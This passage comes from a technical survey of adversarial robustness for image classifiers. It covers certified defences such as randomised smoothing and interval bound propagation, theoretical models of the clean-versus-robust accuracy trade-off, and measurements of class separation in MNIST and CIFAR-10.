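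Confidence-calibrated training passes this check. Its 11.9 percent error on MNIST at an epsilon of 0.4 would imply a classifier with about 88 percent accuracy at 0.2, which is less than the 92.65 percent that Sharma and Chen's network, trained at 0.2, achieved at that epsilon under PGD.

The same halving gives a fairer baseline for systems that reject inputs, whose accuracy at 8/255 should be compared with an ordinary network's accuracy at about 4/255. On CIFAR-10, the confidence-calibrated network had 32 percent accuracy at 0.03, which is close to 8/255, while the ResNet-18 that Hou and Liu trained at a fixed 4/255 had 56 percent at 4/255 under AutoAttack.

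## Certified robustness at small and large radii

Attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, while certificates give a lower bound by proving that no perturbation within a given radius changes the prediction. A model's certified accuracy at ε is the share of test images that it classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε.

### Certificates from noisy copies

Randomised smoothing turns any network into a classifier with certificates in the L2 norm. The network labels many copies of an image, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel, and the system returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if this label has a probability of at least p, it cannot change under any perturbation shorter than

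$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, an image whose noisy copies get the same label 99 percent of the time has a certified radius of 0.58 at σ = 0.25 and 2.33 at σ = 1.

The proof looks for the network that would suffer most from a perturbation δ, among all networks that give the label with probability p. That network has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ, and the perturbation lowers its probability of giving the label to

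$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

This bound stays above one half as long as δ is shorter than R. At p = 0.99 and σ = 0.25, a perturbation of length 0.5 leaves a probability of at least 63 percent, but one of length 0.6 could lower it to 47 percent. As *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains, the bound depends only on p, σ and the radius, so it applies to any architecture.

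Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling.

1. Label 100 noisy copies and pick the most common label.
2. Label 100,000 new copies and count how often that label appears.
3. Convert the count into a lower bound on p that holds with 99.9 percent confidence.
4. Return the label and its radius if the bound exceeds one half. Otherwise, abstain.

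### How the noise level limits the radius

The number of noisy copies sampled per image limits the radius that can be certified at each σ. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on p is 0.001 to the power 1/100,000, or about 0.99993. The radius is then 3.81σ, which is 0.95 at σ = 0.25, 1.91 at σ = 0.5 and 3.81 at σ = 1. This limit rises very slowly with more copies, and reaching 5σ would take about 24 million. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image with 100,000 copies, so 24 million would take more than seven hours per image.

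The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, in percent, for a ResNet-50 trained on images with the same level of noise as in testing.

| σ | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | **67** | **49** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 57 | 46 | **37** | **29** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | **19** | **15** | **12** |

The lowest noise level is best up to a radius of 0.5, the middle one at 1.0 and 1.5, and the highest one from 2.0 onwards. A summary table in the paper lists the 19 percent at radius 2.0 under σ = 0.5, which must be an error because the largest certifiable radius at that noise level is 1.91. These figures come from only 500 images, so the three-point lead of σ = 0.25 at radius 0.5 is less certain than its ten-point lead on clean images.

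The cap produces all the zeros in this table, but it does not explain every change in the ranking of the σ values. On CIFAR-10, where Cohen and colleagues certified the full test set, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.75 was 25 percent with σ = 0.25 and 32 percent with σ = 0.5. At 1.5, it was 8 percent with σ = 0.5 and 14 percent with σ = 1. In both comparisons, the radius was below both caps. On clean images, the ranking was reversed, and accuracy fell from 77 percent with σ = 0.25 to 66 percent with σ = 0.5 and 47 percent with σ = 1.

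Raising σ increases the factor that multiplies Φ⁻¹(p) in the certified radius, but the added noise also hides more of the image and so lowers p. An image with p = 0.99 at σ = 0.25 has a radius of 0.58, and it keeps that radius at σ = 1 if p is 0.72. For a clear image, p may stay above 0.72 and the radius will grow, but the classifier may no longer label most noisy copies of a difficult image correctly. The noise level therefore acts much like a training budget, although it does not limit the size of the noise in the same way. At σ = 0.25, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image typically has a length of about 14, far more than any perturbation the certificate covers.

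### Interval bounds and larger training budgets

Certificates for L∞ attacks often come from interval bound propagation (IBP), which tracks the lowest and highest value that each unit in the network could take. Each pixel starts with the interval from x − ε to x + ε. If a layer computes Wz + b and its inputs have interval midpoints μ and half-widths r, its outputs have

$$\mu'=W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r,$$

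where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU acts on the two ends of each interval separately. IBP certifies the image if the lowest possible score for the right class is above the highest possible score for every other class.

These intervals can be much too wide because IBP ignores how the units' values depend on each other. Suppose two units both copy a pixel of value 0.5, and the network's score margin for the right class is the first unit minus the second, plus 0.1. The true margin is 0.1 whatever the pixel's value. At ε = 0.1, IBP lets each unit vary separately between 0.4 and 0.6, so it bounds the margin between −0.1 and 0.3 and cannot certify the image. It can certify the image only when ε is below 0.05.

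Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, showed that networks can learn to keep these intervals narrow. Their training loss combines the ordinary loss on clean images with the loss on the worst scores the intervals allow. The budget has to rise gradually from zero during training. Without that schedule, MNIST networks trained at 0.4 reached at most 11.35 percent accuracy, the same figure Sharma and Chen got when adversarial training failed at 0.4.

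A network can be trained at one budget and certified at another. Gowal and colleagues trained MNIST networks of several sizes at budgets of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, then checked them using an exact solver with a time limit for each image. The table shows the training budget that gave the highest certified accuracy at each test budget, for IBP and for an older certified method from Wong's group.

| Test budget | IBP: best training budget | Clean | PGD | Certified | Older method: best training budget | Clean | Certified |
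|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 98.94 | 97.89 | 97.77 | 0.1 | 98.92 | 96.99 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 98.34 | 96.10 | 95.52 | 0.2 | 96.78 | 92.73 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 98.34 | 93.88 | 91.95 | 0.3 | 86.48 | 73.08 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 98.34 | 89.66 | 85.12 | – | – | – |

IBP did best when trained at a budget larger than the test budget, wherever the experiment included one. The older method always did best when the two budgets were equal, probably because it lost so much clean accuracy as the training budget grew. IBP lost only 0.6 points of clean accuracy when the training budget rose from 0.2 to 0.4.

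Gowal and colleagues say that training at a larger ε produces robust models that generalise better. It may also help by forcing the intervals to become narrower. On CIFAR-10, intervals alone certified 44.12 percent of images at 2/255, and the exact solver raised this to 50.02 percent. For the network trained for 8/255, the solver raised the certified share only from 31.56 to 32.04 percent. Narrower intervals cannot be the only reason, because adversarially trained MNIST networks in the same study, which don't use intervals, also did best against PGD at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 when their training budget was larger than the test budget.

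For CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues trained their IBP networks at budgets 10 percent above the ones they certified. Raising the budget from 2/255 to 8/255 lowered clean accuracy from 70.16 to 49.49 percent, while adversarial training in the same study lost about five points over the same range. At least with IBP, then, certified training loses more clean accuracy than adversarial training as the budget grows.

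### Training with smaller boxes

Later methods reduce this cost by propagating intervals through only part of the ball. *Certified Training* (2022) introduced one called SABR, whose loss *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) writes as

$$L_{\text{SABR}}(x,y)=\max_{x'\in B(x,\,\varepsilon-\tau)} L_{\text{IBP}}(x',\,y,\,\tau),$$

where τ is much smaller than ε. With ε = 8/255 and τ = 1/255, PGD searches within 7/255 of the image for a bad point x′, and IBP then bounds the loss in a box of half-width 1/255 around it. In the example with two units, a box of half-width 0.01 gives a worst margin of 0.08 instead of −0.1, so training no longer pushes the network to fix a weakness that it doesn't have.

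A low SABR loss does not guarantee robustness over the rest of the ball, so a verifier must check the whole ball after training. SABR improved both clean and certified accuracy over earlier methods. A related method, MTL-IBP, uses a weighted average of the IBP loss over the whole ball and the loss under a PGD attack, which may search a larger radius than the one to be certified.

Some of the reported progress came from better tuning. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) automatically searched each method's settings, including a factor that scales the training ε, to find the full set of networks whose clean accuracy could not rise without lowering certified accuracy, or the reverse. They found better settings than the published ones for most methods, including older ones. With these settings, recent advances looked much smaller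 than claimed, especially at larger radii.

Kaulen and colleagues found that no method was best throughout. SABR generally did better where clean accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP gave stronger certificates. They also found that several settings interact to determine the trade-off between clean accuracy and certified robustness. A comparison of two certified networks trained at different ε is therefore weak evidence about the effect of ε unless the other settings were tuned for each network.

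### A noise level for each input

In randomised smoothing, some images would get their largest certified radius from a small σ and others from a large one. Choosing σ separately for each image could therefore remove much of the trade-off between certified accuracy at small and large radii. An image counts towards certified accuracy at ε if its radius for the correct label is at least ε, so a system that always picked the σ with the largest such radius would do at least as well at every ε as any fixed σ.

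However, an attacker may be able to change which σ the system picks. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) identifies this as a possible flaw in existing input-dependent methods, because Cohen's proof needs the same noise distribution for the original and perturbed images. Suppose the system picks σ = 0.25 for an image and certifies a radius of 0.58. If a perturbation of length 0.3 makes it pick σ = 1, the perturbed image goes to a different smoothed classifier, which the certificate does not cover.

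Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) proved in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* that the guarantee holds if σ is constant in a ball around the image. The certified radius is then the smaller of the ball's radius and the usual certified radius. Their system uses smoothing twice.

1. A smoothed estimator, with a fixed noise level of its own, picks σ from a short list. Its certificate gives a radius R_σ within which the choice cannot change.
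2. A second smoothed network classifies the image using the chosen σ, which gives a radius R_c.
3. The system certifies the smaller of R_σ and R_c.

If R_c is 1.2 and R_σ is 0.7, the image gets a radius of 0.7. The estimator uses a noise level at least as high as any on the list so that its own cap on the radius does not limit the result. To train the estimator, Sun and colleagues certify each training image at every σ on the list and use the best σ as the image's label.

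Each of the two certificates can fail by chance, so the system splits the allowed failure rate of 0.1 percent between them. With 100,000 samples, the split lowers the cap on the certified radius only from 3.81σ to 3.79σ. Hou and Liu's TCN has no such protection for its budget input.

Some earlier methods kept σ constant by storing regions around test images, which made predictions depend on earlier images. Another always picked the largest σ that could certify the image, which was often too large. Compared with earlier input-dependent methods on CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues report relative gains in certified accuracy of 15.6 percent at a radius of 0.5, 20.0 percent at 0.75 and 15.7 percent at 1.0. (A relative gain of 20 percent would raise an accuracy of 40 percent to 48 percent.) On ImageNet, they report gains of 8.6 to 17.1 percent at radii from 0.5 to 1.5. Their system needs about 60 percent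 more computation per prediction than ordinary smoothing.

### Reading a low certified accuracy

Gowal and colleagues show an MNIST image of an eight that a small network still classified correctly after 200 steps of PGD with ten restarts at a budget of 0.1. An exhaustive search then found a perturbation within the same budget that made the network classify the image as a two.

A low certified accuracy is harder to interpret, because the bound may be loose. Cohen and colleagues prove that a smoothed classifier can resist every perturbation and still have a certified radius close to zero. For example, suppose the input is a single number, and the network labels it B between −0.61 and 0.61 and A everywhere else. With σ = 1, the network labels noisy copies of the input 0 as A about 54 percent of the time, which gives a certified radius of only 0.1. But moving the input in either direction makes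 A more likely, so no perturbation can change the smoothed classifier's prediction.

Real networks probably fall between that case and one where the bound is exact. At an L2 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the best of Cohen's networks had 43 percent certified accuracy and 66 percent clean accuracy. The ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-18 in Dai's experiments had 67 percent accuracy under AutoAttack at that radius and 88 percent on clean images. Part of the 24-point gap in robustness may come from the loose bound or from adversarial examples that AutoAttack missed. Neither can explain the 22-point gap in clean accuracy, so smoothing does lower clean accuracy here.

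The uncertainty can also grow with the budget. For the MNIST networks trained with IBP, the gap between the certified and PGD figures is 0.12 points at a test budget of 0.1 and 4.54 points at 0.4.

A smoothed classifier can also abstain on inputs within the certified radius. A perturbation just inside that radius can leave the majority label barely ahead, and the system will abstain if it samples too few noisy copies of the input to confirm the lead. Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker could force frequent abstentions with such perturbations, even though the majority label has not changed.

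Certified accuracy is only a lower bound on true robust accuracy, so when certified curves cross, as those for different σ do, the true robustness curves may not. One network is provably more robust than another if its certified accuracy exceeds the other's accuracy under attack. In Gowal and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, the IBP network had 32.04 percent certified accuracy, while PGD reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 24.05 percent. The adversarially trained network was more accurate on clean images, with 79.67 percent against 49.49 percent, so the true robustness curves of these two networks must cross somewhere below 8/255. This reversal comes from the training method, not the training budget, and applies only to these networks. Mądry's larger network was more accurate under PGD at 8/255 than either of them.

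## Why the best classifier changes with the budget, even with unlimited data

The best classifier may change with ε even when the exact data distribution is known. Robustness curves may therefore cross even without the limited data and imperfect optimisation that affect trained networks. A model with two Gaussian classes is simple enough to show this by hand.

### Two Gaussian classes

An input x is a list of numbers, called features. Its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each feature equals y times its own fixed mean, plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. The two classes are therefore centred on μ and −μ, where μ is the list of means. A linear classifier with weights w predicts the sign of w·x.

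For an input of class +1, the worst L∞ attack moves every feature by ε against the sign of its weight. This lowers the score w·x by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The noise gives the score a standard deviation of ‖w‖₂, so the classifier's robust accuracy is

$$A_w(\varepsilon)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu-\varepsilon\|w\|_1}{\|w\|_2}\right).$$

If no mean or weight is negative, the numerator is the sum of wᵢ(μᵢ − ε) over all features, so the attack has the same effect as lowering every mean by ε. The best weights are then wᵢ = max(μᵢ − ε, 0). A feature whose mean is below ε gets no weight, because the attacker can more than cancel that mean.

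Suppose the data has one strong feature with a mean of 2 and a hundred weak ones, each with a mean of 0.2. At ε = 0, the best weights equal the means, so w·μ is 4 + 100 × 0.04 = 8, ‖w‖₁ is 22 and ‖w‖₂ is √8. Under attacks of 0.2, this classifier's accuracy is Φ((8 − 0.2 × 22)/√8), or 89.8 percent. The same calculation gives the rest of the table, in percent.

| Optimal for | Strong weight | Each weak weight | Clean | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
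|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | **99.8** | 98.0 | 89.8 | 38.9 |
| ε = 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 99.7 | **98.4** | 94.4 | 68.6 |
| ε = 0.2 | 1.8 | 0 | 97.7 | 97.1 | **96.4** | **94.5** |

On clean inputs, the weak features together give 97.7 percent accuracy, as does the strong feature alone. An attack of ε = 0.2 reduces the weak features' accuracy to chance, while the strong feature alone still gives 96.4 percent. From 0.2 upwards, the best classifier stays the same because it already ignores the weak features. It remains more accurate than chance until ε reaches 2, where the attacker can cancel the strong feature too.

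The table shows the same asymmetry as Hou and Liu's grids. The classifier designed for a budget of 0.2 is two points below the best on clean inputs, whereas the clean classifier is 6.6 points below the best at 0.2. But designing for a budget larger than the test budget never helps here, so the gains that Sridhar's group and others measured must come from something the model leaves out, such as a finite training set.

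### Clean error and boundary error

Zhang and colleagues' split of robust error, the starting point for TRADES, helps to explain why the optimum moves. An input counts as an error at budget ε either because the classifier is wrong without an attack or because it is right but has a margin of at most ε:

$$1-A_f(\varepsilon)=\Pr[f(x)\ne y]\;+\;\Pr[f(x)=y,\ \text{margin}\le\varepsilon].$$

The right-hand term is the boundary error. For a fixed classifier, clean error is the same at every budget, while boundary error is zero at ε = 0 and never decreases as ε grows.

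In the Gaussian example, switching from the clean classifier to the one for a budget of 0.2 raises clean error by 2.1 points, from 0.2 to 2.3 percent. At a test budget of 0.1, the switch lowers boundary error by 1.2 points, which is less than the increase in clean error, so total robust error rises. At a test budget of 0.2, it lowers boundary error by 8.6 points, from 9.9 to 1.3 percent, so total robust error falls.

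This split holds for any classifier and any data, so it does not prove that a trade-off exists. There would be no trade-off if a single classifier brought both terms to zero.

### Why a more complex classifier cannot do better

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) proved in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* that a linear classifier is optimal among all classifiers when the two Gaussian classes are equally common. A deep network therefore has no advantage in this model, even though it can compute more than a weighted sum of features.

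In their argument, the attacker chooses one list of shifts z, with no entry larger than ε, and uses the same z for every input, subtracting it from those of class +1 and adding it to those of class −1. The classes are then centred on μ − z and −(μ − z), and no classifier can separate them with accuracy above Φ(‖μ − z‖₂). The attacker's best z cancels as much of each entry of μ as ε allows, which leaves the shrunken means. The linear classifier that uses these shrunken means as its weights reaches this limit. At ε = 0.1 in the example, ‖μ − z‖₂ is √4.61, so no classifier can exceed 98.4 percent accuracy.

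Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, restate the result in a simpler form. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise, the best weights are

$$w=\Sigma^{-1}(\mu-z),\qquad z=\arg\min_{\|z\|\le\varepsilon}(\mu-z)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\mu-z),$$

for an attack limited in any L-p norm with p of at least 1. With unit variance and the L∞ norm, this is the shrinking rule above.

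They also give two tasks that are equally easy without an attack but not under one. With 3,600 features, the budget in their example is 0.1. In the first task every feature has a mean of 0.1, and in the second a single feature has a mean of 6 and the rest have means of zero. The best clean classifier makes about one error in a billion on either task. Under attack, no classifier can do better than guessing on the first task, while the error rate on the second only doubles, to about two in a billion. So clean accuracy alone doesn't show how much robustness is possible.

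### The choice of norm, rare classes and a third class

With L2 attacks, the trade-off in the worked example disappears. An L2 attack of size ε lowers the score by ε‖w‖₂, so robust accuracy becomes

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu}{\|w\|_2}-\varepsilon\right),$$

and the same w is best at every budget. An L∞ attacker can move a hundred weak features by ε each, whereas an L2 attacker has to divide a fixed length among them.

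This depends on the noise being equal in every feature. Suppose a feature has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.05. It is almost perfectly reliable on clean inputs, but an L2 attack of size 0.2 makes it useless. Bhagoji and colleagues trace such non-robust features to a mismatch between the norm that limits the attacker and the norm that describes the data's spread.

For one classifier to be best at every budget, the classes also need to be equally common. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, proved that with unequal classes the best decision threshold moves as the L2 budget grows, so no classifier is best at two different budgets. In their illustration, ‖μ‖₂ is 1, a fifth of the inputs belong to class +1, and ε is 0.5. By their formula, the best threshold along the direction of μ is 0.69 for clean inputs and 1.39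 for attacked ones. Moving from the first threshold to the second lowers clean accuracy from 88.8 to 86.3 percent and raises robust accuracy from 79.2 to 81.4 percent. The loss in clean accuracy comes from the rare class, where the share of clean inputs classified correctly falls from 62 to 35 percent.

Imbalance cannot explain the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of images in every class. But Dobriban and colleagues found that with three classes, a trade-off can appear abruptly. Suppose three equally common classes lie on a line at −2, 0 and 2, with unit variance. The best clean classifier puts thresholds at −1 and 1 and has 78.8 percent accuracy, which falls to 58.9 percent under attacks of size 0.5. A classifier that never predicts the middle class has only 65.2 percent clean accuracy, but keeps 62.2 percent under the same attacks. The most robust classifier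 switches from the first to the second at an ε of about 0.41, where clean accuracy drops by more than 13 points at once. A class whose region is narrower than 2ε has no robust inputs, so the classifier does better by giving that region to the neighbouring classes.

### Features that an attacker can reverse

The Gaussian optimum shifts weight away from weak features gradually. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a distribution with a much sharper conflict. The label y is again +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d features are each Gaussian with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

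With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the average of the weak features has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01. Its sign matches the label 99.9 percent of the time. An L∞ attack of 0.06, or 2η, moves the mean to −0.03y, and the sign then matches only 0.1 percent of the time. The strong feature is 1 or −1, so the same attack cannot change its sign, but that sign matches the label only 95 percent of the time even without an attack.

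Perhaps some cleverer combination of the features could be both accurate and robust. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues rules this out. If a classifier's clean error is at most δ, then against any L∞ attacker with ε of at least 2η,

$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

At p = 0.95 the right-hand side is 19δ, so a classifier with 99 percent clean accuracy has at most 19 percent robust accuracy, and one with 96 percent clean accuracy has at most 76 percent robust accuracy.

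The proof considers an attacker who always reverses the weak features. Call an input consistent if its strong feature points to the same class as the distribution of its weak ones. Clean inputs are consistent with probability p. After the attack, a consistent input of class +1 has exactly the distribution of a clean, inconsistent input of class −1. The classifier cannot distinguish them, so it is right about the attacked input just when it would be wrong about the clean one. If a and b are its error rates on clean consistent and inconsistent inputs, then

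$$\text{clean error}=pa+(1-p)b,\qquad \text{accuracy under this attack}=(1-p)a+pb.$$

When p is at least one half, multiplying the clean error by p/(1 − p) gives at least (1 − p)a + pb, which proves the bound. For instance, to reach 99 percent clean accuracy at p = 0.95, a classifier can be wrong on at most a fifth of the inconsistent inputs. Those inputs are rare without an attack, but under attack 95 percent of inputs look like them and have the opposite label, so the classifier is right at most 19 percent of the time.

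More data would not help, because the bound covers every classifier, including one designed with full knowledge of the distribution. The bound applies only from a budget of 2η upward, but the best choice of features changes at a smaller budget. Used alone, the average of the weak features is 97.7 percent accurate at a budget of 0.01 and 84.1 percent at 0.02. The strong feature becomes more accurate than this average at a budget of about 0.014.

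Tsipras and colleagues looked for this pattern in real images by training linear classifiers to tell MNIST fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight to pixels with almost no correlation with the label. Adversarial training at an L∞ budget of 0.2 gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold, much as the optimal classifier in the Gaussian model drops every feature whose mean is below ε. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 14.95 to 74.65 percent. They then used ordinary training on only the best-correlated pixels, and with few enough pixels the resulting classifier was more robust than the adversarially trained one. The choice of features therefore explains much of the robustness here, though a linear classifier on two digits is much simpler than a deep network on photographs.

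For deep networks, they measured only the loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 92.20 percent with ordinary training to 89.64, 86.54 and 79.57 percent with adversarial training at 2, 4 and 8/255. Training only on attacked images explained just part of this drop. When half of each batch was clean, the network trained at 8/255 recovered five of the 12.6 points of clean accuracy it had lost, but its robust accuracy fell by more than four points. Clean accuracy also fell with L2 training, to 88.38 percent at 80/255 and 75.75 percent at 320/255. The Gaussian model with equal noise and equal classes predicts no such loss in L2, so either the model is too simple for these images or training failed to find the best network.

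### Distances between classes in image datasets

The classes in these theoretical models overlap because a Gaussian has nonzero density everywhere, so even the best classifier makes some errors on clean inputs. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) argues that image classes do not overlap, and that the trade-off seen in practice is therefore a fault of current training methods.

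Two images with different labels force a classifier to make an error only if an attacker can turn both into the same image. In the L∞ norm, this requires the distance between them to be at most 2ε. Yang and colleagues measured the distance from each training image to the nearest training image of another class. Half the smallest distance is the budget at which an attacker can make the closest pair identical, and half the average distance is the budget needed for an average image and its nearest neighbour from another class.

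| Dataset | Budget they consider usual | Smallest distance | Closest pair can meet at | Average image can meet its neighbour at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.212 | 27/255 | 61/255 |
| SVHN | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.094 | 12/255 | 34/255 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 23/255 | 63/255 |

Restricted ImageNet groups a subset of the ImageNet classes into broad kinds of animal. The measurement excluded one SVHN picture labelled both one and five, three Restricted ImageNet pictures labelled both cat and dog, and a few very noisy images. Distances from test images to training images of another class were larger still, with a minimum of 0.220 on CIFAR-10.

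At the usual budgets, then, an attacker cannot turn two of the remaining images from different classes into the same image. Yang and colleagues prove that if the whole distribution is separated in this way, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. It gives each input the label of the nearest image among all those that could occur. If the classes are at least 2r apart and an attacker moves an image by less than r, the image is still within r of its own class and more than r from every other, so its label does not change.

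They point out that the distribution Tsipras's group used is not separated, and that the group's theorem requires ε to be at least 2η. They conclude that the trade-off in image classification is "not intrinsic".

### Why training may still not find such a classifier

The proof uses the distance to every image that could occur, but the measurements cover only images in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this difference and expect high accuracy and robustness on these test sets. They extend this expectation to new images only by assuming that the datasets represent the whole distribution.

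That assumption is a strong one in high dimensions. A sample from the distribution of Tsipras's group would also pass the distance test. With 10,000 weak features and 10,000 examples of each class, some feature will differ by more than 4 in practically every pair, whereas 2ε is 0.12. Yet by the theorem, no classifier can be both accurate and robust on new examples from that distribution, so wide gaps between sampled images cannot rule out an unavoidable trade-off.

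Images with different labels can be more than 2ε apart even when the labels follow no pattern, as Yang and colleagues' own control experiment shows. When they gave the CIFAR-10 training images random labels, the smallest distance between images with different labels fell from 0.212 to 0.125, which is still twice the 0.062 needed at 8/255. The average hardly changed, at 0.476 compared with 0.479. They reasonably take the smaller minimum as a sign that real classes are better separated than random ones. But a perfectly robust classifier also exists for the random labels on these images. It would be a lookup table and could not label new photographs.

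Another of their experiments shows that an ordinary network can at least represent such a classifier. They trained networks with access to the test images, and on CIFAR-10 these reached 100.00 percent clean accuracy and 99.99 percent accuracy against PGD at epsilon 0.031. Adversarial training without the test images gave 83.51 percent clean accuracy and 43.51 percent robust accuracy. The network trained this way had about 93 percent robust accuracy on its training images, so much of its robustness did not carry over to new images.

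Yang and colleagues blame poor generalisation. They found that dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy. With TRADES, it raised robust accuracy from 48.58 to 52.32 percent. A theory of unavoidable loss did not predict this improvement, but the network is still far from 100 percent. The gap does not settle which side is right, because a network trained on the distribution of Tsipras's group could also memorise its training examples and fail on new ones.

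People seem to be better evidence that an accurate and robust classifier exists, since small perturbations rarely fool them. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use brittle features that people ignore. If so, a robust network might match human accuracy and still be less accurate than an ordinary network.

Optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible, gives a more exact version of the distance test. Bhagoji and colleagues pair up examples from two classes that an attacker could make identical, since any classifier must get one of each pair wrong. For two equally common classes, the pairing that matches the most examples gives the lowest error any classifier can achieve. They found that the gap between this limit and the error of existing robust networks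 widens as ε grows, especially on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues note that the limit is zero for standard datasets at typical budgets.

The lower limit on error rises if we assume that unseen images lie around the known ones. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) replaces each image with a cloud of Gaussian noise centred on it. Under this assumption, no classifier can have an error below 25 percent for one pair of CIFAR-10 classes at a budget of 3, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The limit depends heavily on the assumed distribution, and nobody knows whether real photographs fill the space around known ones in this way.

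### Perturbations that change the true label

All these results assume that the correct label stays the same throughout the ε-ball. Once ε is large enough to change what a picture shows, the usual definition of robust accuracy counts the wrong answer as correct. For example, if an attacker can redraw a three as an eight within the budget, a classifier counts as robust only if it still calls the eight a three.

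In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered MNIST digits within L∞ budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 and asked people to label the results. People often read a different digit, more often at 0.4 than at 0.3, while robust networks kept the original label. Some of those networks were certified to keep their label under such changes, so the guarantee forced them to disagree with the human readers.

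These altered digits show another limit of the distance measurements. The nearest image that a person would label differently can be much closer than the nearest one in the dataset. The closest MNIST training images of different classes are 0.737 apart, but a change of 0.3 can be enough to make a new image that people put in another class. Similarly, Addepalli's frog starts to look like a deer at 16/255, although no two CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are within 54/255 of each other.

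Tsipras and colleagues attacked robust networks at 32/255 on CIFAR-10 and at 0.25 on Restricted ImageNet, and the resulting images often looked like another class. They write that training at such budgets would be impossible because the attacks can change an image's true class. This claim is too strong for MNIST, where the budget they list is 0.3, which they also used for training. It is only slightly exaggerated for CIFAR-10, where Shaeiri's group did train a network at budgets up to 32/255, but with a clean accuracy of 33 percent.

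### Which explanation fits which budget

On CIFAR-10, perturbations that change an image's true class can explain little of the clean accuracy lost at budgets up to 8/255. Balaji's example of a bird that becomes a deer at 8/255 shows that such perturbations exist, but most images at this budget still clearly show their original class, and no two training images of different classes are close enough to become identical when both are perturbed by up to 8/255. Either robust networks give up weak features that help on clean images, or training fails to find a classifier that would keep both clean and robust accuracy. Both explanations are consistent with the theory, and the distance measurements are not enough to determine which is correct.

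At 16/255, doubtful labels become part of the problem, but they do not yet seem to be the main part, because Addepalli's group recovered most of the lost accuracy by changing other parts of the training method. By 32/255, attacks can change the apparent class of many images, so even a perfect training method would have to lose clean accuracy or disagree with human labels. Even at this budget, very little of the problem comes from pairs of actual CIFAR-10 images from different classes that can be perturbed into the same image. The closest pair meets at 27/255, but an average image does not meet its nearest neighbour from another class until about 61/255.

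The order is different on MNIST. Tsipras and colleagues measured clean accuracy of 99.31 percent after ordinary training and 98.99 percent after training at 0.2, so there is almost no trade-off at small budgets. At 0.3, perturbations can already turn some digits into others, and from 0.37 they can make the closest pairs of training images identical. Training collapses at 0.4 for a different reason, since a gentler schedule avoids the collapse. At 0.5, no classifier can do better than guessing.

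## The part played by limited data and model size

Much of the accuracy lost in adversarial training may come from too few training images or too small a network. A classifier with high clean and robust accuracy could exist even if training doesn't find it. In that case, more data or a larger network should reduce the accuracy loss at each perturbation budget. If the task itself forces a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, that trade-off would remain even with unlimited data.

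Robustness learned on CIFAR-10 carries over poorly to new images. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a wide network that classified nearly all attacked training images correctly but only 47 percent of attacked test images. Its accuracy on clean test images was about 87 percent, so most of the test errors appeared only under attack. On MNIST, robust accuracy was around 90 percent and differed little between training and test images.

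### How many examples robustness needs

Schmidt and colleagues studied two Gaussian classes, as in the model above, but their learner has to estimate the class means from examples. The data have d features, whose means have a typical size of 1. If the standard deviation of the noise, σ, is at most a constant times d to the power ¼, one example is enough for a clean error of at most 1 percent. The learner multiplies the example by its label and uses the result as the weights. Each weight is mostly noise, but over thousands of features the noise largely cancels.

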